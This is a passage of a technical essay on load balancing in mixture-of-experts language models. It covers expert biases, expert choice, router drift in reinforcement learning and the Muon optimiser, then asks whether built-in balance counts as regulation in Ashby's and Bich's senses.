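| Penalty without a limit | Uneven local batches | All four tokens go to A until the router's weights change |
| Balanced assignment | Poorly matched tokens | t1 and t3 go to B, their second choice |
| Sinkhorn routing | Poorly matched tokens, and some uneven batches after rounding | t1 and t3 go to B |
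| Hash table | Poorly matched tokens, and uneven batches when a word is very common | The table decides, whatever the scores |
| Expert choice | Tokens with no expert | t1 gets both experts and t4 gets none |
| Soft MoE | Tokens with very little weight in any slot | t4 fills less than 5% of one slot |
| Expert Threshold | Tokens with no expert, and uneven local batches | t4 gets no expert; if u replaces it, B has three tokens and A has two |
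| Fixed-step expert bias | Uneven local batches, and poorly matched tokens once the biases have adjusted | All four go to A at first; t3 and then t1 move to B over the next two batches |
| Quantile balancing | The same, with a shorter delay | All four go to A at first; t1 and t3 move to B in the next batch |

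## Fine-tuning, replaced routers and changed architectures (2022–2026)

Most of the results so far come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a broad mixture of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a narrower set of examples, and they often change the architecture or the optimiser for the next model. Three things could keep the experts' loads balanced after such a change. The code may still apply the same rule, such as giving each expert two tokens out of four. The stored numbers, such as expert biases or the cut-offs of Expert Threshold routing, may still fit. And the router may have learned, while the rule was in force, to spread its scores so evenly that the loads stay nearly balanced without it.

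Suppose fine-tuning raises all of A's scores in the toy case by 2, to 7, 6, 5 and 4, and leaves B's alone. A price of 1.5 on A used to split the tokens evenly. A now leads B by 3, 5, 2.5 and 4 points, so with that price it still wins every token. Any price between 3 and 4 restores the even split, with t2 and t4 at A as before. How soon a method gets there depends on what it stores and whether it still updates it:

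| Method | After the change | Loads of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen price | A's price stays at 1.5 | 4 and 0 in every batch |
| Fixed-step bias, step 0.4 | A's price rises to 2.3, then 3.1 | 4 and 0 for two batches, then 2 and 2 |
| Quantile balancing | The first batch sets a new price | 4 and 0 for one batch, then 2 and 2 |
| Balanced assignment | The current batch sets the price | 2 and 2 at once |
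| Expert choice | Each expert takes its top two | 2 and 2 at once |
| Expert Threshold, frozen cut-offs | The cut-offs stay at 3.5 and 2 | 4 and 2 in every batch |

Expert choice even selects the same tokens as before, because adding 2 to a whole column doesn't change the ranking within it. (This holds for raw scores. If the layer applies a softmax first and has more than two experts, a rise in A's scores can reorder the other columns.)

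Fine-tuning can also make expert choice leave more tokens without an expert while its loads stay the same. If fine-tuning changes only one of the original scores, raising B's score for t2 from 1 to 3.2, B's two best tokens become t1 and t2, which are also A's two best. Both experts still process two tokens and MaxVio is still zero, but t3 and t4 now have no expert, where before only t4 had none. The balanced assignment would send t1 and t4 to A and t2 and t3 to B, because it has a constraint for every token as well as for every expert. So anyone who fine-tunes an expert-choice model has to track the share of tokens without an expert as well as the load.

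### Frozen and moving biases

DeepSeek (2024) trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, DeepSeek kept the expert biases, which act as prices, fixed for the last 500 billion tokens, about 3% of the run.

DeepSeek-V4 seems to have kept updating its biases throughout pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a single step size for them, 0.001, and no later value, although it does list a late change to the weight of another loss term. Its account of post-training doesn't mention the biases, so they may have been updated, frozen or put on some other schedule. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and merged them by having one student model learn from more than ten of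 these teachers. The treatment of the biases matters because each specialist sees a narrow slice of text, where biases fitted to a broad mixture are most likely to be wrong.

Hernanz describes Kimi K3's quantile balancing rule but doesn't say whether Moonshot keeps updating the biases in post-training or freezes them. If it keeps updating them, they lag the new data by one batch. If it freezes them, the first row of the table above applies.

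The harm from a freeze depends on how much of the balance the biases were providing. Hernanz cites an audit of released models that gives some idea of this. In some layers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, adding the biases pushed the highest-scoring expert out of the selection for most tokens. In DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it did so for almost no tokens in any layer. Removing the biases would therefore change the routing of most tokens in those Kimi and GLM layers, while the DeepSeek models already send nearly every token to its highest-scoring expert. The DeepSeek routers appear to have learned most of their balance, at least on the kind of text used in the audit.

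Updating the biases during fine-tuning gives only a limited guarantee of balance. Han and Zhong proved that the fixed-step rule brings every expert within E − 1 tokens of its even share, which is very close in a large batch. But the proof assumes that the step is small enough and the scores stay fixed, and fine-tuning changes the model that produces the scores. The rule can also be too slow for a short fine-tuning run, because at the usual step of 0.001, a correction of 0.8 takes at least 400 updates.

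Evidence on how new data affect a bias-balanced model is limited. Hernanz describes a study of OLMoE models trained from scratch in which the first expert layer was already hard for the bias to balance and became the worst-balanced layer after the data mixture changed. The study reports per-layer results for only one run per balancing method, so this evidence is close to anecdotal.

The same imbalance arises without further training when a service's users mostly send one kind of text. DeepSeek describes this as a drawback of balancing over whole batches. To address it, DeepSeek runs extra copies of busy experts, which spreads the work over more hardware without changing any routing decisions.

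### Fine-tuning on a single subject

*CIPHER-MoE* reports that 10% of the experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received over 88% of the routed load on a domain-specific dataset, almost nine times their even share on average. The model had been pretrained with expert biases and a small penalty, but neither the stored biases nor the router's learned scores kept the load even on this text. The main text doesn't say whether the biases were still being updated, so we can't tell whether updates would have helped.

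The paper then compares this natural routing with the most rigid rule imaginable, a fixed rotation. For a layer with E experts and k per token, the j-th expert of the token at position t is

$$e_{t,j}=1+\big((t\,k+j)\bmod E\big),\qquad t=0,1,2,\dots,\quad j=0,\dots,k-1$$

With six experts per token, the first token goes to experts 1 to 6, the second to experts 7 to 12, and so on, wrapping around after the last expert. Expert loads never differ by more than one token. The rotation ignores the scores, the word and its context, so it uses even less information than a hash table.

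After fine-tuning on problems from linear programming and operations research, the models scored as follows on four tests (in per cent):

| Model | Routing during fine-tuning | NL4Opt | OptiBench | Bench4Opt, feasibility | Bench4Opt, operations research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | Fixed rotation | 88.93 | 66.17 | 70.93 | 48.73 |
| V4-Flash | Natural | 93.08 | 68.00 | 71.51 | 51.02 |
| V4-Pro | Fixed rotation | 89.27 | 64.67 | 74.42 | 54.31 |
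| V4-Pro | CIPHER | 92.04 | 65.33 | 67.44 | 59.14 |

On V4-Flash, natural routing scored higher on all four tests, by 0.6 to 4.2 points, but each training step took 37% longer. On V4-Pro, natural routing ran out of memory before completing its first step, so its scores are unknown. The practical case for a built-in rule in fine-tuning is that, without enforced balance, it may be impossible to train a large enough model on limited hardware.

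The rotation does less damage than one might expect, given that it discards everything the router learned. This may be partly because a shared expert still processes every token. It also matters whether the models used the rotation or their original router at test time, which the main text leaves unclear. If they used the original router, the experts were fine-tuned on arbitrary tokens but tested on the kinds of tokens they had received in pretraining.

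CIPHER, the paper's own rule, is a compromise between token choice and expert choice. Each token picks its experts as usual, and each expert then keeps only the tokens most similar to its routing vector, up to a fixed capacity. This caps each expert's load but guarantees no minimum, because an expert can only keep tokens that picked it. On V4-Pro, CIPHER beat the rotation on three of the four tests and lost by 7 points on the fourth. Its weighted average was 69.02 against 68.59, a difference too small to be strong evidence that CIPHER is better.

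Compared with natural routing, the version of CIPHER that drops rejected assignments lowered the weighted average by 0.5 points on V4-Flash and raised it by 0.8 on both DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. Training ran 1.42, 1.94 and 1.14 times as fast, respectively. All three models had used expert biases in pretraining. A capacity rule introduced only during fine-tuning can evidently provide most of the speedup without a visible loss of accuracy, as long as it follows the router's scores.

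In the older fine-tuning results of Zhou and colleagues, unrestricted expert choice beat a hash table. Those results don't show how many tokens went without an expert on the new tasks, which is the failure illustrated by the toy case.

Some teams deliberately concentrate the load during fine-tuning. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, add a trainable bias to each expert's score, and this bias falls for experts that contribute little to the target task. To preserve the knowledge in those experts, two "condenser" experts process every token and learn from it, each with a weight that the router sets.

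With this method, OLMoE averaged 70.2% on seven arithmetic benchmarks after one of the tuning runs, compared with 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. On four harder benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters gained 3.9 points. The comparison changes the biases and the condenser experts together, so the gain might come entirely from the condenser experts. The description of the biases is also confusing. He and colleagues write that less relevant experts accumulate negative biases, but they pick the experts with the lowest biases as condensers and describe these as consistently active. Under the usual balancing rule, the busiest experts have the lowest biases, but then the less relevant ones should have high biases. Still, the results make it hard to argue that good fine-tuning requires even loads. For a narrow task, balance matters mostly because it keeps devices from running out of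 memory or holding up the others.

### Reinforcement learning and router drift

Reinforcement learning puts a further demand on the router. The model first writes answers, usually on software built for fast generation, and a separate training program then raises the probability of the good ones. *Router Drift Control* (2026) writes $\mu$ for the policy that generated the text and $\pi_\theta$ for the one in training. Algorithms of this kind compare the two with a ratio for each token:

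$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

where $y_t$ is the token and $c_t$ is everything before it. A ratio far from 1 is supposed to mean that training has changed the model's prediction. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can also mean that the same token went to different experts in the two programs. *PR2* (2026) calls this router drift and notes that it can make the ratios much noisier.

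In the toy case, t1 goes to A at a price of 0.99 and to B at 1.01, so a tiny change in price sends it through a different network. A bias that moves between generation and training can therefore change a token's experts even if the model's weights stay the same. The problem is worse for a rule that computes its prices from the current batch. The training program groups answers into different batches than the generator did, so balanced assignment and expert choice could route a token differently even with identical weights and no stored prices. Both papers define drift for token choice, and their definitions don't cover this extra source.

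One remedy is routing replay, in which the training program records which experts an older copy of the model used and forces the same choice while it computes the gradient. According to *PR2*, this makes the ratios more stable, but it can keep gradients from reaching experts that would become active after later router updates. Replay also prevents the balancing rule from controlling the load during the training step. If the recorded routes send most tokens to a few experts, the training step does too, even if the biases have since changed. However, the training program can calculate each expert's load in advance from the recorded routes, so it could place the busy experts on different devices before the step starts.

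*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reduces a token's influence on the update when its routing has drifted. It multiplies that influence by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the token's routing drift summed over the layers, so a $d$ of 0.7 roughly halves it. The method also sets a lower limit on this factor. Limits of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but 0.2 slowed learning because tokens with a large drift contributed almost nothing. The paper also considers freezing the router and tests two variants of replay.

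Xiaomi froze the router of MiMo-V2.6 during reinforcement learning. Hernanz reports that it did so after the busiest expert in one layer reached 16 times its even share, a MaxVio of 15, in a model that uses expert biases. Freezing stops drift from the router's own updates, but the router's inputs can still change because the layers below it keep learning. Numerical differences between the training and generation programs also cause drift. To prevent these differences, DeepSeek-V4's developers wrote its core routines to give bit-identical results in both.

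### Changing the routing rule of a trained model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model trained with token choice could switch to expert choice. They replaced the selection rule in LLaDA-MoE, a diffusion language model, and left everything else, including the expert weights, unchanged before fine-tuning the model for mathematics, programming and medical questions. One version kept the capacity constant, and another gave the experts more tokens as the text filled in.

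| Benchmark | Token choice (%) | Expert choice (%) | Expert choice, varying capacity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 53.9 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 46.1 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 35.6 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| Average | 52.6 | 53.6 | 54.9 |

The conversion clearly didn't break the model, and it made generation 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, but it is much less certain that it improved accuracy. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests, so the average counts programming twice, and all of the gain from varying the capacity comes from programming. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the first 1.6 points amount to two or three problems. Every score is also the model's best at any point during fine-tuning, which favours whichever run fluctuates most. On GSM8K, both versions of expert choice scored a point below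 token choice.

The scores come from models that had had some time to adapt, so they don't show how well LLaDA-MoE worked immediately after the switch. Measuring that would be the most direct test of whether router scores learned under one rule suit another. But a team that plans to fine-tune anyway can replace the routing rule, at least in a diffusion model.

Sparse upcycling, a 2022 method, makes a larger change by turning a dense model into a mixture of experts. It copies the trained feed-forward network into every expert of a layer and adds a new router. In encoder-decoder language models, it uses expert choice in the encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and token choice in the decoder, which writes the output from left to right.

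An upcycled model starts with no stored prices and an untrained router, so only the routing rule can balance the load across experts. Expert choice does this from the first step, but it also leaves some tokens without an expert from the first step. Because the experts start as identical copies, it doesn't matter at first which one processes a token, but a token that no expert picks loses a computation that the dense model used to give it.

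### Changing the number of experts

When a developer changes the number of experts in a trained model, a rule like expert choice only requires recalculating how many tokens each expert takes. With half as many experts, each takes twice as many tokens. There is no such formula for stored prices. If one expert is removed, its tokens go to the remaining experts with the highest price-adjusted scores for them, not necessarily evenly, and the remaining prices then need new values.

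He et al. removed experts from two trained models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, to see how much the rarely used ones contribute. Performance fell by more than 10% even when they kept the most active 75%. The rarely used experts apparently held knowledge that the most active ones lacked, so an uneven load isn't proof of wasted parameters. But the experiment didn't measure the load of the remaining experts, so it doesn't test whether any form of balance survives the removal. A direct test would remove experts from a model with expert biases and measure the loads once with the biases frozen and once with them still being updated.

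The evidence is better for models that have an unusual number of experts from the start. *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes preliminary runs with 96 experts, where each token goes to only one. Adding fixed-step biases to a balancing penalty made the lower layers much less balanced than the penalty alone. After 2,000 steps, the least used expert received no tokens, while the busiest received nearly 40 times its even share, or almost half of the batch.

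The report explains that an even load is hard to achieve in the lower layers of such a model. Most experts stay below the average load, so the rule keeps raising their biases, and the expert with the highest bias at each step takes most of the tokens. Raising all the biases equally is harmless, because only the differences between them affect the selection, so the trouble must come from differences between biases that are larger than the differences between the tokens' scores. The tokens then move together from one expert to another, as in the toy case with a step of 2.

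This doesn't happen in every very sparse model. The one that Jin and colleagues trained with fixed-step biases used an even smaller fraction of its experts per token, and its load spikes did not visibly harm the final loss. The number of experts per token, the distribution of scores in the lower layers and the interaction with the penalty could all explain the difference. Success with a step size in one architecture is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

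### A new optimiser and an old balancing rule

Some changes unrelated to routing also affect balance. In 2026, Muon replaced AdamW, the standard optimiser for years, for the weight matrices of most leading open mixture-of-experts models. An optimiser turns gradients into weight updates. Muon takes a running sum of a matrix's gradients, decomposes it as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the update in each direction, and keeps only $UV^{\top}$, so the update is equally strong in every direction.

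Hernanz expected Muon to make balancing easier because it gives all experts updates of about the same size. AdamW tends to give busy experts larger updates than idle ones, which reinforces the feedback loop that leads to routing collapse. With Muon, the correlation between an expert's load and the size of its updates fell from 0.38 to 0.02, as expected, but the first expert layer became harder to balance.

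The experiments used small models with 32 experts, four per token, and fixed-step biases. To measure how much the biases have to correct the router, the study uses their span, the largest bias in a layer minus the smallest. The span stays near zero if the router spreads tokens evenly by itself and grows if all tokens favour the same experts. The following results are averages over three runs of a model with 55 million active parameters. The load is measured over about 760 steps after the learning rate reached its peak, and all columns except the loss refer to the first expert layer.

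| Optimiser | Validation loss | Span of the biases | Load of the busiest expert, relative to an even share | Similarity of the router's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW throughout | 3.253 | 0.095 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Muon throughout | 3.175 | 0.198 | 4.06 | 0.41 |
| Muon, but AdamW for the router | 3.177 | 0.175 | 6.63 | 0.39 |
| Muon at half the learning rate | 3.166 | 0.119 | 1.73 | 0.40 |

Muon gave a clearly lower loss, which is a good reason to adopt it, but it roughly doubled the amount of balancing the biases had to do. This increase appeared in every run of four experiments. It came from using Muon on the parts of the network outside the router, whichever optimiser trained the router itself.

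The last column points to the mechanism. With Muon, the vectors that enter the first router resemble each other, because they share a direction. Write c for the average input and $w_i$ for expert i's row in the router's matrix. The expert's score for token t, before the sigmoid, is then

$$w_i^{\top}x_t=w_i^{\top}c+w_i^{\top}(x_t-c)$$

The term $w_i^{\top}c$ is the same for every token. If it is large for some experts and small for others, the same few experts score highest for every token. This is the toy case with A's scores raised by 2, except that a new optimiser caused the shift instead of new data. The biases can cancel it, but this takes hundreds of steps, during which those experts are overloaded.

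To check that the shared direction caused the imbalance, Hernanz repeated the first 3,000 steps, subtracting the average input from each vector before it reached the router. The busiest expert then carried 1.11 to 1.16 times its share, about the same as with AdamW, and the loss hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the shared direction was the cause, since the experts still received the original vectors. It is not known why Muon creates the shared direction, and using Muon on only part of the network did not reproduce it.

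The balancing rule still helped. Without biases, the busiest expert under Muon carried 7.7 to 7.9 times its share, almost the maximum of 8. Quadrupling the rule's step size removed most of the early overload, as did halving Muon's learning rate, which also slightly improved the loss. So a team could probably use Muon with the old rule if it retuned both. But in a larger model with 108 million active parameters, the busiest expert under Muon still carried 2.2 to 2.8 times its share at the end of training, compared with 1.07 times under AdamW.

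These models are very small by current standards, and each comparison rests on three runs. A separate test at about 60 billion parameters, with one run per setting, found the same order early in training, with routing least balanced when Muon trained the network and AdamW trained the router, and most balanced when AdamW trained both. The first expert layer can also become badly balanced without Muon. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW, expert biases and a penalty, and the load on the busiest expert in that layer rose from 4.8 times an even share early in pretraining to about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the figure for the typical layer stayed near 1.2.

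## Does built-in balance count as internal regulation?

When Muon made the same few experts score highest for every token, the stored biases needed hundreds of steps to cancel the effect. Expert choice would have kept the loads equal throughout, and a hash table would not have reacted, because it ignores scores. All three rules hold the load near a target, but only the biases do so by measuring the load. Whether that makes the biases the only real regulators of the three depends on the definition of regulation, which writers on control dispute.

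### Two definitions of regulation

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) defines regulation more broadly. A system has essential variables that must stay within an acceptable range, and disturbances can push them out of it. A regulator keeps the variables in range by limiting the effect of the disturbances on them. In a heated water bath, the essential variable is the temperature, the range might be 36 to 37 °C, and the disturbances include draughts and cold water. The better the regulator, the less one can learn about the draughts from the temperature record.

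A regulator can be passive or active. A tortoise's shell reduces bites and blows to almost nothing without reacting to them, while a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and answer every move. For Ashby, the essential point is that both block the disturbance. A regulator also doesn't have to set its own goal. Ashby assumes throughout his book that outside considerations have already fixed the acceptable range, as when one device has to keep an incubating room hot and another has to keep a refrigerating room cold.

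Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, want a narrower definition of regulation. They object that biologists use the word for almost anything that compensates for a disturbance. For example, some enzymes slow down when the end product of their reaction chain builds up. This negative feedback keeps the product near a steady level, but they call it "dynamic stability" instead of regulation, because the enzyme is part of the process it steadies and the whole loop depends on the amounts of its own ingredients.

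Regulation in their sense needs a separate subsystem. One of their two main examples is the lac operon, a set of genes that lets a bacterium digest the sugar lactose. One protein blocks the genes unless lactose is present, and a second helps to activate them only if glucose, the better fuel, is absent. The cell makes both proteins, but what they do depends on the sugars around them, not on how much of each protein the cell has made. About four copies of the blocking protein are enough. Bich and colleagues set five requirements:

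1. The system itself produces the regulating part.
2. The regulating part works at its own rate, and the process it regulates doesn't dictate what it does.
3. A specific change in conditions triggers it, as opposed to a change in its own amount.
4. It switches the system between different modes of operation.
5. The new mode copes with the change and so helps the system to maintain itself.

They wrote the list for living cells, so applying it to a neural network is only an analogy. They also say that people usually take regulation in artificial systems to mean that human designers change the parameters.

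The narrow definition is an alternative to the broad one, not a refinement of it. One of its sources is autopoietic theory, which describes a living thing as a network that produces its own components. In *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos call this theory "radically incompatible" with Ashby's approach. Ashby's definition depends on whether the variable stays in range, while theirs depends on what kind of mechanism keeps it there.

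### Four questions about each method

For each balancing method, we can ask whether it measures the load, whether it corrects an uneven load, where the correcting part is, and what training can change. We infer the answers below from how the methods work.

| Method | Measures load? | Corrects it? | Where the correcting part sits | What training can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing penalty | Yes | Over many batches | Training loop | The load itself, if text prediction outweighs the penalty |
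| Hash table | No | No | Nowhere | Nothing about the assignment |
| Expert choice | No, it ranks scores | No error can arise | Assignment code | Which tokens an expert gets, but not how many |
| Auction | No, it compares bids | Within the batch | Assignment code | Which tokens an expert gets, but not how many |
| Sinkhorn routing | Yes, as total shares | Within the batch, apart from rounding | Assignment code | Which tokens an expert gets and, after rounding, slightly how many |
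| Fixed-step bias | Yes | In later batches | Training loop | The scores, which the biases then follow |
| Quantile balancing | No, it ranks scores | In the next batch | Training loop | The scores, which the prices then follow |

No method in the table puts the part that corrects imbalance inside an expert. The penalty changes the router's weights, but the code that counts the tokens is part of the training loop, so only the changes to the weights remain after training ends.

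Li similarly distinguishes routing, which works token by token, from balancing, which gathers counts over many tokens and feeds the result back. He treats them as separate layers of control in one closed loop. When engineers even out the work by copying busy experts, as DeepSeek does, the whole correction happens outside the model's computation.

### The hard cases

A hash table protects the load passively: changes in the router's scores cannot affect it, because the table does not use them. But the table gives no protection against a batch that repeats one word unusually often. So even on the broad definition, it regulates against only the first of these disturbances.

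Expert choice also resembles a shell in that the load can't vary, but it keeps the load fixed by adjusting each expert's cut-off. When all of A's scores rise by 2 in the toy case, the sort raises A's cut-off by 2, and A still gets two tokens. The sort compensates for the disturbance before any expert has done any work. Ashby's example of this kind of regulator is a mouse that reacts to the threat of a cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike. A stored bias can't do this for an unexpected batch, because the rule adjusts it only after the load has become uneven.

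The auction contains a feedback loop that restarts with every batch, in which rising prices redirect outbid experts to other tokens. The experts do not regulate one another through this loop, because the assignment code computes every bid from the router's scores and no expert network runs until the auction is over.

The stored bias best fits the usual engineering description of a feedback loop, which Bich and colleagues summarise as a sensor that detects a deviation, a corrector that works out a response and an effector that carries it out. Here the token count is the sensor, used to detect deviations from the average load. The update rule is the corrector, and the bias is the effector because it changes which experts the layer selects.

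Under the narrow definition, though, the bias is closer to the enzyme than to the lac operon, because it reacts to the same load it steadies. It roughly satisfies the second requirement, since it changes only between batches and receives no gradient. It fails the first because engineers wrote the update rule and the model doesn't produce it. It also fails the fourth because it moves up and down in small steps while the layer keeps routing in the same way.

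Some training systems switch modes. Selective Sinkhorn routing alternates between token choice and matching, but at random rather than in response to imbalance. DeepSeek-V4's training system comes closer because a jump in the loss triggers a temporary switch to a second routing mode that corrects the problem. However, the switch serves to stabilize training, not to balance the load, and it also fails the first requirement.

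The broad definition also explains a limit of stored prices. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns a regulator that has $V_R$ possible responses to $V_D$ possible disturbances. If no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes satisfies

$$V_{\text{outcome}}\ \ge\ \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

so only more variety in the responses can force down the variety in the outcomes.

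Suppose a training step contains eight micro-batches on different subjects, and any fixed set of prices gives each a different pattern of loads. The step uses one set of prices, so $V_R$ is 1 and all eight patterns remain. At most one of them can be even. This agrees with the local imbalance that Neitemeier and colleagues found even with exact quantiles. Removing the imbalance would require a separate response to each micro-batch, which matching and expert choice can provide.

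### Inside the model or outside it?

The argument that built-in balance is internal regulation is strongest for expert choice and exact matching. The sort in expert choice and the auction in exact matching are steps in computing the layer's output, just as the softmax is. Without that step, the layer's output is undefined unless another rule replaces it. The experts also learn their weights under the rule throughout training, and nothing outside the layer has to detect and correct an imbalance.

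Rigidity doesn't make a rule external either. Enzymes and cell membranes are parts of the cell, yet Bich and colleagues describe them as constraints, meaning structures that channel a process without being changed by it over the period in question. An assignment rule channels tokens in much the same way.

The same biology can also support calling built-in balance external. Enzymes and membranes belong to the cell because the cell makes and maintains them, but nothing in a mixture-of-experts model makes or maintains the assignment code. No expert receives information about another's load or can enforce a share of the tokens. An engineer can replace the rule without changing any weights, as Zhang and colleagues did when they converted LLaDA-MoE to expert choice.

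The designers also chose the target. Ashby distinguishes a controller, which sets the target, from a regulator, which works to meet it, and he shows that a perfect regulator gives the controller complete control over the outcome. In routing, the designers therefore have the most control over the load when the balance is exact, which is nearly the opposite of what "self-regulation" suggests.

Two secondary accounts suggest that Ashby would have resisted the word as well. According to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, he claimed in a 1962 paper that there is really no such thing as self-organisation. Complexity Digest's *[Classics] Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) describes his view that the homeostat, the machine he used to study adaptation, had no inborn tendency to change itself and adapted only because an upper level rearranged the lower one at random. By this reasoning, a balancing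 rule is an upper level acting on the routing, and it is internal only if we count that level as part of the system.

Ashby treats the boundary of a system as provisional and moves it when a problem requires it. If the system is the set of experts, every balancing rule is outside it. If the system is the whole layer, the sort and the auction are inside, but the code that updates the biases is not. If the system is the whole training system, even the penalty is inside.

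### Experts that activate themselves

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, seem to offer a way around the problem, because they remove the router and let each expert determine its own activation. Expert i multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix of its own, $A_i$, takes the length of the result as its confidence, and subtracts a learned threshold $b_i$:

$$G_i(x)=\max\big(0,\ \lVert xA_i\rVert-b_i\big),\qquad\text{expert } i \text{ runs if } G_i(x)\ge\theta$$

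The setting θ is the same for all experts. The layer has no softmax or top-k step, so no expert has to outscore another.

The abstract lists load balancing among the centralised designs that the method eliminates, but the balance still comes from a training loss. For each expert, one term of the loss multiplies the fraction of tokens on which it ran by its average $G_i$. A second term does the same for each token, to even out the number of experts per token. The training loop then adjusts the weight λ of the whole loss after each step:

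$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t\,(1+\eta)^{\operatorname{sign}(\rho_t-\rho_\infty)}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the fraction of all token–expert pairs that were active, $\rho_\infty$ is its target, and η is the step size.

This feedback controls the total activity, not the load of each expert. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and four tokens, and the target is for half of the token-expert pairs to be active. If A runs on all four tokens and B on none, four of the eight pairs are active. The total is on target, so λ does not change, even though the imbalance is the worst possible.

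The loss still pushes A's activity down, but it doesn't push B's up. If $G_B$ is zero for every token, B gets no gradient, even from the text-prediction loss, so only a change in its inputs could reactivate it. Liu and colleagues start all the thresholds near zero so that every expert is active early in training and can specialize before the loss pushes activity down more strongly.

The design may well be good. At the largest size tested, perplexity fell from 24.58 for a standard mixture-of-experts model to 19.97, with about the same computation and 8% more parameters. But the balance isn't self-imposed. The experts apply their thresholds locally, while the training loop supplies the count, the target and the pressure to meet it. That feedback stops when training ends, although the thresholds remain.

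### Balance that the router has learned

A router that has learned to spread its scores evenly might have a better claim to internal regulation. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* models this as a congestion game, in which the tokens are players, the experts are resources and crowding makes an expert less attractive. Let $q_i$ be the quality of expert i, which the paper estimates from the router's scores, and let $\mu_i$ be the expert's share of the tokens. At equilibrium, no token can do better by changing its choice, and the shares satisfy

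$$\mu_i\ \propto\ e^{\,q_i-\gamma\mu_i}$$

The term $\gamma\mu_i$ acts as a price that rises with the load. Fitted to successive checkpoints of OLMoE, γ is about 14 early in training, peaks at 36 to 39 after 30,000 to 40,000 steps, and ends at 8.5. The paper concludes that balance takes priority first in training, and quality later. In OpenMoE-8B, γ stays at zero for the first 600 billion tokens, then shows a similar rise and begins to fall.

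The penalty explains little of the final value, and the paper counts the rest as balance that the model has internalised. But the effect is small in absolute terms. OLMoE has 64 experts, so at γ = 8.5 an expert with twice its even share loses only about 0.13 points compared with an average expert, while the spread in estimated quality between experts is 2.24. The paper also acknowledges that the game predicts the loads no better than an ordinary softmax, with errors of 0.199 and 0.200 respectively.

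A more basic reason not to call this learned balance a regulator in the fencer's sense is that the router scores each token separately, with no information about how busy an expert is, so routing can't respond to crowding during a forward pass. The game describes the result of training as if the tokens had responded to the load. The router has learned a fixed tendency that, like a shell, works against the disturbances that shaped it but can't correct a batch that is unbalanced anyway.

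Matching, expert choice and stored biases all count as regulation under the broad definition, and the first two take place inside the layer. None of them counts under the narrow definition. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) grounds biological purpose in a living system's ability to control its own dynamics so as to maintain itself. Routing rules don't fit that account either. A model with badly uneven loads is slower and often worse, but nothing in the model acts to maintain it. Built-in balance is probably best described as an external rule that the model carries out internally.

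### Frequency, accuracy and influence

Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, objects that load-balancing biases "track frequency, not accuracy". An overloaded expert's bias falls whether the expert handles its tokens well or badly.

This is true of the update rule, which uses token counts and no measure of error. It is less convincing as a criticism, because the prediction error still trains the router's scores and the biases don't enter the output weights. The objection is stronger when the busy expert is the best one for its tokens, as in Kool and colleagues' toy problem, because the bias then sends tokens to a worse expert to meet an inappropriate target.

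Wong's alternative keeps a running average of each expert's squared error and multiplies the expert's score by the inverse of that average, which he calls the expert's precision. He tested it with four experts, some noisier than others. The precisions ranged from 0.43 to 13.5. The final loss was 0.0734, compared with 0.0815 for an ordinary router. When two experts swapped noise levels partway through, the ordinary router never recovered and ended with a loss of 0.1544, while Wong's router reached 0.0733.

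These are very small experiments in which each expert has its own error. In a large language model, the layer adds up the outputs of several experts and later layers transform the sum, so there is no separate prediction to score for each expert. Favouring accurate experts would also give them more tokens and so more training, which is the feedback loop behind routing collapse. A measure of accuracy would probably have to be combined with load control.

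Even perfect control of the load doesn't give the experts equal influence. The layer's output is a weighted sum, so the size of an expert's contribution to a token is its weight times the length of its output vector:

$$\text{contribution}_i(x)=g_i(x)\,\lVert\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)\rVert$$

In the toy case, the balanced assignment sends t2 and t4 to A and t1 and t3 to B. Each expert has a load of 2, but their total weights depend on how the layer computes $g_i$:

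| Weight given to the chosen expert | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax value | 1.83 | 0.65 |
| Sigmoid of the score, as in BASE | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| Rescaled to 1 for every token | 2 | 2 |

With softmax weights, A has 2.8 times the weight of B for the same amount of work. But if B's output vectors were three times as long as A's, B's total contribution would be larger, at 1.94 compared with 1.83 for A.

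Training can change both factors while MaxVio stays at zero. The router can give very little weight to a token that the rule has forced on an expert, or the expert can learn to produce an output near zero for it. Both possibilities follow from the formula, but how often they occur in large models is an empirical question.

Contribution size is still only a rough guide to influence, because two large outputs can cancel each other and later layers can amplify a small one. A more direct test is to remove an expert's output and measure how much the predictions change. When He and colleagues removed rarely used experts, load was again a poor guide to influence.

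### Checks and balances in a composite agent

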